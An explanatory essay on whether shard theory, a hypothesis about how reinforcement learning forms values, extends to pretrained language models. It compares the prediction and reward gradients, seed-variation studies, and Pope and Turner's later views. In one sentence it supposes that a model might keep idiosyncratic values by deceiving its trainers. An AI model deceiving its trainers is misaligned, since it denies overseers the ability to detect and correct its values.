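# Whether shard theory, built for reinforcement learners, applies to pretrained language models

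## What shard theory claims and how language models are trained

Shard theory is a hypothesis about where an agent's values come from. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who research AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed it in 2022. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts and is changed by training so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In their view, such a learner develops many separate influences on its decisions rather than one overall goal. Each influence is active in certain situations and has been strengthened by past reward. They call these influences shards, and use them to explain both human values and the values that AI systems may acquire.

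Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, don't fit this account neatly, because most of their training consists of predicting text and reward usually comes in only near the end. Yet they already have stable behavioral tendencies before training with reward begins. Whether shard theory covers those tendencies depends on how much the theory relies on reward.

### What a shard is

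Pope, Turner and colleagues developed the idea in *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of essays that they began to publish on the AI Alignment Forum in July of that year. The central essay, which concerns human values, defines a shard fairly narrowly as a computation in a network, natural or artificial, that becomes active in certain contexts, influences decisions, and results from past reinforcement in similar situations. This last requirement is the reinforcement-history condition. The essay uses "value" broadly to mean any such influence, from a passing pull towards a drink to the principles a person would defend in an argument.

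In shard theory's stock example, a baby flails at first and gets a little juice in its mouth by luck. The sugar activates reward circuitry that the genome has wired into the brain below the cortex. Many computations were running in the cortex at that moment, and credit assignment is the process of determining which of them to strengthen. The episode is called a reinforcement event because reward leads the learning process to strengthen computations that were just active.

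The rule for assigning credit can be crude. David Udell, who worked on the research programme, suggests in his August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, that the brain might strengthen whatever computations differ from those active a moment earlier. Such a rule also strengthens useless twitches, but a twitch does not reliably come before sugar, so later rewards do not keep strengthening it. They do keep strengthening the computation that amounts to "pouch in view, reach for it". That computation is then more likely to run the next time a pouch comes into view, and if the baby gets its juice, the cycle repeats. After enough rounds the baby has a juice shard, which is inactive unless juice is present or something brings it to mind. The shard can also grow by linking up with other computations. If crying brings an adult who moves the pouch within reach, credit assignment strengthens the crying along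 with the reaching.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile, which can trigger reward just as sugar does. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke.

In both accounts, reward changes the learner, but the learner need not want reward. Udell gives the example of heroin. People know it would activate their reward circuitry very strongly, but most avoid it because they can see that their other values would suffer afterwards. This is evidence against the view that people seek reward as such. It is weaker evidence for shards in particular, since an agent with one fixed goal, such as good health, would also refuse heroin.

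### Prediction built the world model, reward built the values

Pope and Turner's account of people assumes that the cortex starts out largely random and that the brain does both self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning. If the cortex starts out largely random, the genome has no ready-made concept of juice to attach a desire to, so a baby has to learn both the concept and the desire. Self-supervised learning means learning to predict some parts of the data from other parts, without rewards or human labels. Udell gives the example of a brain that guesses what is at the edge of the visual field and then checks by looking. He thinks any very capable reinforcement learner needs something like this, because rewards are too rare to teach a random network how a complicated world works.

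So self-supervised learning was part of shard theory from the start. According to the theory, it builds the world model, which is the learner's internal picture of what exists and what leads to what, and reward builds values on top of that model. A network trained only to predict text has therefore had the training that is supposed to supply concepts, but not the reward that is supposed to make it care about any of them.

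The division of labour was never quite strict, though. Udell supposed that a prediction loop plausibly trains all of the brain's computations, and he used the loop to fill a gap in the theory. As people get older, they become better at learning from past mistakes, sometimes long after the event and with no new reward or punishment, which crude reward circuitry cannot explain. Udell suggested that shards might affect which experiences the brain keeps feeding into its prediction loop, and so strengthen themselves or weaken their competitors. This is a guess, and he admitted that it was underexplained. Still, at least one proponent in 2022 was willing to accept that prediction could change a shard's strength.

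Shard theorists also claim that most shards attach to concepts in the world model rather than to raw sensations or the reward signal. The baby's juice shard, for example, can steer the baby towards juice that it remembers but cannot see. A network therefore cannot have a shard for something it does not represent, so even in the original theory, values depend on what the network learns through prediction.

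The proponents also describe shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for the way an active computation influences the learner's planning. Suppose that recalling a memory of juice has tended to produce plans that ended in juice. Reinforcement will then have strengthened that recall. If the baby's brain has never tried some other way of influencing the plan, the juice shard should be no more likely to use it than any random alternative. By default, a shard carries out what reward has already strengthened and does no planning of its own, which makes it much less than a little agent inside the agent. The proponents did not specify what form the bids take or how a brain or network adds them up.

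Shard theorists also expect values to be strongly path dependent: the order of early experiences shapes what the learner ends up valuing. Suppose a very simple learner initially expects no reward from any action and always repeats the action that has earned the most reward so far. The first action that earns any reward becomes its habit, and it never tries the rest. Two copies of this learner in the same world, with the same rewards available, can settle permanently into different habits. More sophisticated learners can foresee how an experience would change them. Udell describes someone who turns down the best offer from a law school for fear that life there would feed an egoistic streak. Guided by their present values, this person avoids reinforcement events that would strengthen a value they oppose.

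### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short chunks, often just a few characters long. Its first and longest stage of training is pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the task as predicting what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book, a news article, a piece of code or a conversation on a web forum.

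Step by step, it goes like this. The network receives the opening and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that the document actually contains and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | tokens so far)

Suppose a document contains "the baby reached for the" and the next token is "juice". If the network gave "juice" a probability of 0.2, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 1.61. At a probability of 0.25, it would be about 1.39. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. This repeats token by token over an enormous body of text. The process doesn't label text as good or bad, so if the document contains an insult at that point, the update makes the insult more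 likely, just as it would a kind remark.

Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. Marks and colleagues point out that a network needs some grasp of how to multiply to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. They also show a story completed by a Claude model that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and a plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. The network that comes out of pretraining, before any further training, is called a base model.

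Post-training covers all training after pretraining and turns the base model into an assistant or agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based either on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes a check. Reinforcement learning is normally the first stage of a language model's training to use reward in the shard theorists' sense.

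*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released with all their data and intermediate versions. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings. Elapsed time is a poor measure of influence on behaviour, however. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Any effect reward has on a model's dispositions still comes late in training, after prediction has already shaped the network.

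The stages have also become less distinct than their names suggest. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues train their base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, deliberately including instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training. A final stage extends the length of text the model can handle. The network still only predicts the text it is given. But if another model wrote the instruction data or reasoning, and that model had been through reinforcement learning, some of the effects of reward could reach the base model through that text.

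Other researchers have added reward to pretraining itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and it receives a positive reward if the prediction matches the text and zero otherwise. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token, compared with a prediction made without the reasoning. A model trained in either way has a reinforcement history of a sort, though the reward measures only success at prediction. These methods depart from the usual recipe, which *RLP* describes as next-token prediction first and reinforcement learning last. A base model made by that recipe can fairly be described as trained without reward.

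Researchers can also directly compare models from before and after reward training to investigate which dispositions were there before the first reward. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, with their post-trained versions, and some of them with intermediate versions too. In one line of Olmo 3 models, the developers applied reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

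### The problem for the theory

Developers can get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model through context alone. In a case that Marks and colleagues cite, the prompt consisted of fourteen earlier conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, followed by the user's request. The most probable continuation is then another helpful reply. Something in the network becomes active in that context and influences what the model writes, which meets most of the definition of a shard. Only the history of reinforcement is missing, so whether a base model can contain a shard depends on whether a shard must result from reward.

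Under a strict reading of the 2022 definition, shard theory covers only reinforcement learners and so does not apply to base models. A defender could consistently accept this limit, but the theory would then not explain most of what a language model is disposed to do. Its proponents wanted it to cover more. Udell already included predictions about language models among the theory's less confident ones, because supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning. Pope offered an account of how values could exist in a generative model, one that produces data resembling what it learned from.

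The easy way to extend the theory is to drop the condition and call every context-dependent influence a shard. The theory would then lose its predictive content, meaning what it rules out that rival theories don't. Suppose a base model writes politely when it continues a business letter and rudely when it continues a quarrel on a forum. One could explain this with a polite shard and a rude shard. If the model had been polite in both places, one could explain that with a single polite shard that has a wider context. No result would count against the theory, and even without it, people expect a text predictor to write differently in different contexts.

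The original version was easier to prove wrong. It predicted that a baby who had never been rewarded for drinking juice, or for anything like it, would have no juice shard. It also predicted that a trained reinforcement learner would pick up many different stand-ins for reward, each with some influence on its behaviour. Udell contrasted this with the rival views that the learner adopts a single stand-in more or less at random, or that it always pursues reward itself. An experimenter could in principle find either of these in a trained agent, which would count against the theory.

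Defenders of shard theory could extend it to language models by keeping its mechanism. They would have to show that prediction error selects and strengthens the computations active in a given context, similarly enough to reward that the theory still rules out the same things. Or they could replace reward with a different mechanism, as long as it also rules something out. They would then have to name dispositions that a model could not acquire from a given body of text, or could not show in a given context, including some that a rival theory allows.

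## Next-token prediction compared with reinforcement learning

Udell argues for applying shard theory to language models by defining supervised learning as reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs don't affect what it observes next. In other reinforcement learning, they often do. A robot that turns left, for example, will learn from whatever is on the left. Pretraining fits Udell's definition of supervised learning, because the next document is the same however badly the model predicted the last one. If supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning, then a general theory of reinforcement learners may apply to language models too.

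Udell pointed out that shard theory would be easier to test if it covered supervised learning as well as reinforcement learning, because complicated reinforcement learning experiments are hard to get working, whereas supervised learning is routine.

He was right to count the predictions about language models among the less confident ones. Anything true of every reinforcement learner is also true of the special case, but a claim that relies on the learner's influence over its own data doesn't carry over. Shard theory makes claims of both kinds. Training could strengthen whatever contributed to a success even if the learner had no influence over its data. But a learner without that influence could not turn down an offer to protect its values, as Udell's law student does.

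### A single prediction

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the logit of token a, and π(a) is the token's probability in the current context. Since the probabilities add up to 1, raising one logit makes every other token less likely.

Let y be the token that the text actually contains. The pretraining loss is −log π(y). Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, give its gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss on chosen examples. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the change in each logit, leaving out the step size, is:

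prediction update to z_a = 1[a = y] − π(a)

The term 1[a = y] equals 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.

For comparison, suppose the model learns from reward. As in *One-Token Rollout* (2025), the context is the situation and the next token is the action. The model samples a token s from its own probabilities and gets a reward r of 1 if s matches the text and 0 otherwise. Policy gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make the sampled token more probable in proportion to how well it did. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the effect on the logits, which in this case is:

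reward update to z_a = r × (1[a = s] − π(a))

If the model samples a wrong token, r is 0 and nothing changes. If it samples y, the update is identical to the prediction update. That happens with probability π(y), so on average:

expected reward update to z_a = π(y) × (1[a = y] − π(a))

Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first is the one in the text.

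| Token | Probability | Prediction update | Expected reward update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| Third | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

The two updates point in the same direction. Both raise the correct token's logit and lower each wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The expected reward update is a tenth the size of the prediction update, because the model samples the correct token only a tenth of the time. If the logits moved by these amounts, prediction would raise the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to about 0.31, and reward would raise it to about 0.11.

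The reward learner progresses unevenly around this average. In nine attempts out of ten it samples a wrong token and learns nothing, and in the tenth it makes the full prediction update. Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that the learner also learns from wrong tokens. With a baseline of 0.1, sampling the second token would change the logits by (0.01, −0.04, 0.03), making that token slightly less likely next time. The baseline doesn't change the average update.

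Within one context, training a model to predict a text changes its outputs in the same direction as rewarding it for matching the text would. This gives some mathematical support to a shard theorist who wants to call every token of training text a small reinforcement event.

### Many predictions at once

A network doesn't have a separate set of logits to adjust for each context. It has one set of weights, which every context pulls on, and training follows the total pull. Write p for the probability of the correct token in a given context, and ∇p for the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two totals, averaged over contexts:

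reward: average of ∇p

prediction: average of (1/p) × ∇p

Prediction therefore emphasizes contexts in which the model gave the correct token a low probability, and this can make prediction and reward change a shared weight in opposite directions. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.6 in a business letter and 0.1 in a forum quarrel, and raising a shared weight by one unit lowers the token's logit by one in the letter and raises it by one in the quarrel. For a small increase in the weight, the token's log-probability changes at a rate of −0.4 in the letter and +0.9 in the quarrel. These rates sum to +0.5, so prediction raises the weight. Reward multiplies each rate by the token's probability, which gives −0.24 and +0.09. The sum is −0.15, so reward lowers the weight.

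In this example, training on prediction corrects a large error on the quarrel but loses some accuracy on the letter, while training on reward preserves what already works. If a computation in the network depended on that weight, the two kinds of training would push it in opposite directions, even though their directions match on each context alone. Udell's argument therefore doesn't guarantee that prediction and reward will produce the same shards from the same text.

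Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning differ in degree, though. *RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as the weight each puts on ∇p, which is 1 for reward and 1/p for prediction. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models with reward, has a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is between the two when p is small.

| Probability of correct token | Plain reward | GRPO | Prediction |
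|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also shows how to bring reward training closer to prediction. The prediction gradient equals the gradient of the chance of succeeding in one attempt, plus half the gradient of the chance of at least one success in two attempts, plus a third of the gradient for three attempts, and so on without end. Ordinary reward training keeps only the first term. A reward learner that makes more attempts per context can include more terms, which brings it closer to prediction.

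The choice of weight can have a large effect on training. In one experiment from the same paper, researchers trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using either the usual prediction loss or a reward of 1 for sampling the correct label. The classifier improved steadily with the prediction loss but made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy with the reward, even with very many samples per image.

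### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Several research groups used this correspondence in 2025 to improve language model training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a policy gradient method in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and all count as equally good. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as sampling the actions itself and receiving a reward when they match the dataset. If p is the model's probability of producing a match, the reward has to be 1/p to make up for how rarely matches occur, and the gradient is then the same as in the first description.

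A reward of 1/p is odd because it shrinks as the model improves. In the three-token example it starts at 10, and it would fall to about 1.1 once the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9. The reward a baby gets from juice doesn't fall like this as the baby gets better at reaching for it. The implied reward measures how improbable the text was under the model, so it can't indicate that one kind of text is better than another.

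Wu, Zhou and colleagues thought this weighting was harmful and removed it by multiplying each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token. In the three-token example, this gives exactly the expected reward update. They then fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after the modified version. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the modified version raised it to 27.1%. The other four models also averaged higher with the modified version than with ordinary fine-tuning.

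Both methods used the same kind of fixed examples, with no sampling from the model, so the comparison isolates the weight and shows that it affects how a model generalises. Li and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning makes its strongest corrections on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whether those tokens contain valuable new information, errors or arbitrary choices of wording.

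The prediction loss did much better on ImageNet because the image classifier started with little ability, so its successes were too rare for reward to teach it much. The mathematics models had already been pretrained and had useful habits that strong corrections could damage. A network at the start of pretraining is more like the image classifier, so the 1/p weight that distinguishes the prediction loss from reward probably matters a great deal to how base models learn.

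Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining in *Diversity or Precision?*. They treated the choice of each token as a complete episode of reinforcement learning and varied the implied reward while training models with 1 to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The models predicted text about equally well, but some spread their probability over more alternatives than others. When the researchers later applied reinforcement learning to some of these models, those whose pretraining had rewarded the actual next token more heavily did better in mathematics. The implied reward in pretraining can therefore affect how a model responds to later reinforcement learning, even when it hardly changes prediction accuracy.

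Wu, Zhou and colleagues describe the comparison with reinforcement learning as only a theoretical lens. This is fair, because the equivalence holds for one token at a time, in a context that someone else supplied.

### What the equivalence leaves out

In shard theory's juice example, the baby had to get juice into its mouth by luck before reward could strengthen anything. Reinforcement learners generally have to explore: they must try an action before they can learn that it leads to reward. A predictor doesn't have to explore, because the text supplies the correct token. If a model gives that token a probability of one in a million, a reinforcement learner needs a million attempts on average to sample it once, while a predictor makes nearly the largest possible update the first time the token appears in the text.

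Turner relied on the need for exploration when he argued that reward doesn't produce reward maximisers, in comments on a December 2022 summary of shard theory by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC). He imagined that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn an enormous reward through a glitch that required 300 precise actions. Training would almost certainly never teach it to use the glitch, because gradient descent updates an agent only on what it has done. But if a document listed the 300 actions, a language model could learn to predict every one of them without having tried any. Whether this would make the model inclined to perform them is a separate question, but at least the original theory's rule that training reinforces nothing until the agent first succeeds by luck doesn't apply to pretraining.

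Pretraining also lacks on-policy data, meaning training data produced by the learner's own current behaviour. The contexts come from documents, even though the derivation above averages over tokens that the model samples. Li and colleagues warn that sampling the next token from the model doesn't make the whole sequence the model's own. Suppose the text reads "the baby reached for the juice", and the model would have written "spoon". Pretraining corrects the prediction and continues from "juice", so the model isn't trained on what would have followed "spoon" or on how to recover from having written it.

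Shard theory explains behaviour by the current situation's similarity to past ones. In pretraining, the past situations are passages that people or other models wrote. When someone uses a base model to write a long text, the context increasingly consists of the model's own output, including its mistakes. Applying shard theory to this case would require specifying which training passages count as similar to such a context.

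Another difference concerns delayed reward. Policy gradient methods generally credit an action with all the reward that comes after it, which is how the baby's crying can grow stronger along with its reaching. Wu, Wang and colleagues had to end each episode after one token to obtain their equivalence. In pretraining, no token gets credit for what it leads to, so training doesn't push a model to write text that would make the rest of a document easier to predict.

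Pretraining can still teach a model about the future. In the usual language model design, errors on later tokens also change the network's computations at earlier positions, so it can learn to work out in advance what it will need. Many writers also plan ahead, and predicting their documents well may require some representation of their plans. But the prediction loss never selects a token for its consequences, so any planning in a base model has to be explained by the text it learned to predict.

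Finally, a model trained on next-token prediction lacks a reinforcement learner's control over its own training. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope discussed people who keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would eat them. Someone with a single, fixed trade-off between biscuits and fitness would gain nothing from hiding the biscuits. According to Pope, abstract concerns such as fitness are active in many situations, while the desire for an Oreo is active mainly when one is in view. The abstract concerns can therefore prevail by leading the person to control what they see.

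According to LawrenceC, shard theorists predict from this that, during training, shards that plan will steer the agent away from situations that would activate rival shards. The rivals then get no further reinforcement and lose influence. In his toy model, each shard has a score, and the higher that score is relative to the others, the more likely the agent is to follow that shard. If training keeps raising only the planning shards' scores, the probability of following any other shard shrinks towards zero.

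A model can't choose which documents it is trained on during pretraining. Even if it is disposed to write kindly, training will still adjust it to predict cruel documents. So one of the theory's more distinctive mechanisms, in which an agent's values lead it to avoid experiences that would change them, has no counterpart at this stage. Udell described the theory as being above all about agents that influence which reinforcement events they later encounter. By that description, a base model is about as far from the theory's central case as a learning system can be.

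Reinforcement learning in post-training brings back exploration, on-policy data and delayed reward, and gives the model at least some influence over what it learns from. Pope describes this stage as conditioning the distribution that pretraining produced.

### Does the order of training matter?

LawrenceC lists path dependence among nine main theses of shard theory. He says shard theorists expect almost all current reinforcement learning methods to show a large amount of path dependence. He adds that he isn't a member of the group and may have misrepresented some of its views.

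Path dependence can arise in two ways. A learner's early choices may determine which data it gets later, as with the simple learner that keeps repeating the first action that earned any reward. Pretraining rules this out. The random starting weights and the order of the data may also lead training to different results, even when the data as a whole are the same, and this can happen to a predictor as easily as to an agent.

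Some of LawrenceC's examples are of the second type. He cites work by McCoy and colleagues, who repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with different random seeds and orders of examples, and found that the resulting models generalised differently. He also describes small networks that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. These networks saw the entire dataset at every step, so the data had no order, but the frequencies they used internally to do the addition still varied with the random seed. Networks can therefore reach the same behaviour in training by different internal means, and the difference may only become visible in unfamiliar cases.

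However, he has doubts about the thesis. He accepts that reinforcement learners can get stuck when they explore too little, but expects pretraining on large amounts of data to fix many such problems. He also thinks training on varied tasks should remove idiosyncratic values that don't match the reward, unless the model is deceiving its trainers.

Pope's position is harder to reconcile with the thesis. In the AXRP interview, the host suggested that values would be very hard to predict or control if they depend on the order in which shards and concepts form. Pope replied in a written addendum that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". As evidence, he cited a study in which image classifiers with different designs and training data learned to recognise images in a similar order.

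The two positions are compatible if the thesis concerns agents that choose their own experiences and the addendum concerns networks trained on fixed data. But Pope didn't draw that distinction, and he used the point to argue that AI values in general may be predictable. His evidence is also indirect, because classifiers that learn easy images before hard ones might still disagree about images unlike any in their training data. A better test is to pretrain the same language model many times and compare the results.

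### Fifty pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this with models from the Pythia family, which researchers had built for studying how language models learn. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size they added nine new training runs to the existing one, making fifty in all. Every run used the same collection of English documents, about 300 billion tokens, and lasted 143,000 steps. The random seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

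Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across runs of the same size. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the networks' internal states. These results were also stable across seeds. On these measures, the findings fit Pope's view well.

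The result is different for individual answers. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on about five questions in eight. The researchers suspect that all the models were at first choosing the same wrong default answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

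So two runs can get nearly the same score while giving different answers to many of the questions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) later found a similar pattern in the same models' next-token probabilities, which they compared across five seeds per size on 4,662 tokens of text. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were mainly learning how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and after that slowly became more alike again. The larger models converged faster in this last phase. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started, although their predictions of the text had improved throughout.

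The runs came to agree closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and ended training further apart on rare tokens than they began. The results for the largest size need some care because one of the five seeds is one of the two outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) confirms that the probabilities of both outlier runs are far from those of the other runs of that size.

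These studies are weaker evidence about dispositions than about skill, because accuracy can be stable across seeds even if dispositions are not. Training on the text pushes every run towards the correct answer to a benchmark question, but many questions about a model's dispositions have no correct answer. For instance, the text may not settle whether a model should take a stranger's side in a quarrel. Where the text leaves a matter open, the seed can affect the result more.

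Disagreement between models on individual answers doesn't imply that their dispositions are unstable. Two models might each be polite in 70% of business letters but impolite in different ones, so they would disagree in many cases despite having the same overall tendency. Differences in nouns and verbs are also ambiguous, because they could reflect a choice between near-synonyms or a difference in what the models tend to write about.

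Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models for gender bias, which was the closest they came to measuring a disposition. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender, they shifted suddenly towards using male words for people. This suggests that the shared text gave the runs a common tendency at about the same point in training. The bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests, some of them small or poorly constructed, rather than to real differences between the models. If they are right, the variation is not evidence of path dependence.

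The largest of these models is also tiny by current standards, and runs became more alike as the models got larger, so larger models may depend less on the seed. Because each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the documents, the results can't show how much of the difference between runs came from document order, which is what the path dependence thesis is about. To find out, researchers could start several runs from identical weights, shuffle only the documents, and measure one tendency, such as politeness, over enough contexts to separate a lasting difference from noise.

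## How Pope and Turner extended the theory to pretraining

Udell applied shard theory to language models by treating prediction as a special case of reinforcement learning. Pope took nearly the opposite approach, and by 2023 he was describing reward training as a way of sampling from what the model had already learned from prediction. On this view, some of a model's values could come from text, before any reward. Turner later added self-supervised learning to his account of how shards form. Pope and Turner made these changes piecemeal, in comments, project plans and an interview, and the meaning of "shard" shifted as they did so.

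### Language models as test subjects

In 2022 the researchers around Pope and Turner called themselves Team Shard. They first planned to test the theory on CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent crosses a level to reach a coin. They would train an agent, then put it in unfamiliar levels to see whether it pursued only coins, a few of the things that had accompanied coins in training, or all of them. Reaching one of these things would mean a detour from another, so taking the detour would show that the agent gave that thing some weight. The theory mostly predicted that the agent would pursue all of them, and an agent that cared only about coins would have come close to refuting it.

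The team then switched to text adventure games played by language models, expecting to learn more from each run. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* describes the larger plan, which was to work out how training produces values, develop tools for examining a model's written reasoning, and use both to give a powerful language model a chosen value, such as niceness. People would then work on the rest of the alignment problem with that model's help. For the pilot, the team was trying to train GPT-J, an openly available language model, with reward in Microsoft's TextWorld games. The weaker GPT-2 had played too badly, because it tended to write that it had got the gold out of the locked box instead of choosing a valid action.

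The plan kept the original theory's rule that a network can't have a shard for something it doesn't represent, so pretraining would limit which values reward could create. But the team also wanted to study "docile shard formation" in language models. They expected training on fixed data to favour dangerous kinds of coherence less than training where a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Their description assumes that shards can form in a learner with no influence over its data.

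John Wentworth, who was supervising the team in a research training programme, objected to the focus on language models. He thought it had little to do with the theory's core ideas, and that the pressures on learned values would be much easier to understand in toy models. Nobody knew how a large language model represented values, or whether it had any. Behaviour alone would reveal little about this, and a model's written reasoning captures only part of its computation. The team replied that Minecraft agents, which they had also considered, play so badly that one can't tell whether an action reflects a value or a mistake. Very small agents are competent in their toy worlds, but what they learn might not carry over to larger systems. The team accepted that written reasoning would leave out much of a model's computation.

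The text games had a further weakness as a test of the extension. They added reward to a model that had already learned from text, so whatever the model then pursued could have come from the text or the reward. To separate the two, the team would have had to record what the base model pursued in the same games before its first reward.

The group doesn't appear to have published results from the text games, and Pope didn't include them when he described its projects in the AXRP interview in June 2023. His own team was building automatic ways to detect unexpected differences in behaviour between two models, and Turner's was altering the internal activity of language models. The host asked why shard theorists weren't trying to train models the way people grow up. Pope answered that current practice already closely resembles human learning, and that the group lacked the computing power for experiments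 on how language models are trained. The case for the extension therefore had to rest on argument and on other people's experiments.

### Which plans come to mind

Pope told AXRP that people have two kinds of values. Some are tendencies in the brain's generative model, which determine what kinds of plans and outcomes come to mind. Others are discriminative preferences, which rank plans after a person thinks of them.

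He illustrated the generative kind with an experiment on beetles, in which researchers penalise groups that breed too fast. People asked what will evolve tend to think first that the beetles will nobly hold back from breeding. This is a poor prediction, but it reflects what people find fitting. Similarly, someone planning how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her corpse clear.

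Pope compared the discriminative kind to a classifier that detects positive sentiment in a language model's internal states. Researchers can adjust those states to raise the classifier's score, which makes the model write more cheerfully. He suggested that a person's sense of which plans are better can similarly improve a half-formed plan. He warned against treating the score as the thing valued, because the classifier had learned from only 200 examples and the internal state with the highest possible score would probably produce nonsense.

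A base model has generative tendencies almost by definition, since it gives some continuations more probability than others. If most stories about burning buildings in its training text involve firefighters, it will tend to include firefighters when it writes one, even without any reward training. It is less clear that a base model has preferences between plans. It can write a comparison of two plans, but next-token prediction trains it to act on the comparison only to the extent that people in its training text usually did.

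The host pointed out that what comes to mind also depends on habit and on what is easy, which we wouldn't normally call values. Pope partly agreed, but thought values differ mainly in that people endorse them, both on reflection and in each other. Someone might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but they would want to remain a good person. This criterion is hard to apply to a base model, which will write an endorsement of almost any trait in a suitable context. Its tendency to send firefighters and its tendency to put a comma before "and" are both part of the generative model, and Pope's account gives no way to classify only the first as a value.

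When asked whether a single shard could both generate and rank plans, he declined to answer because he saw no evidence either way.

### Reward training as conditioning

Pope regards all behaviour as a sample from a distribution, and reinforcement learning as conditioning that distribution on high reward. One could get the same effect by generating many outputs from the pretrained model and keeping only those with high reward. Reinforcement learning is more efficient because it builds the selection into the model.

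The mathematics comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the pretrained model. Let x be a complete output, r(x) its reward, π0(x) its probability under the pretrained model and π(x) its probability under the model in training. The quantity to maximise is:

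J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π, π0)

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x))

The second line defines the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π puts probability on outputs that π0 considered unlikely. The number β sets how heavily this counts against the reward. The best possible model is then:

π*(x) = (1/Z) × π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write r(x) as β log exp(r(x)/β) and collect the terms, which gives:

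J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same result to AI agents. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

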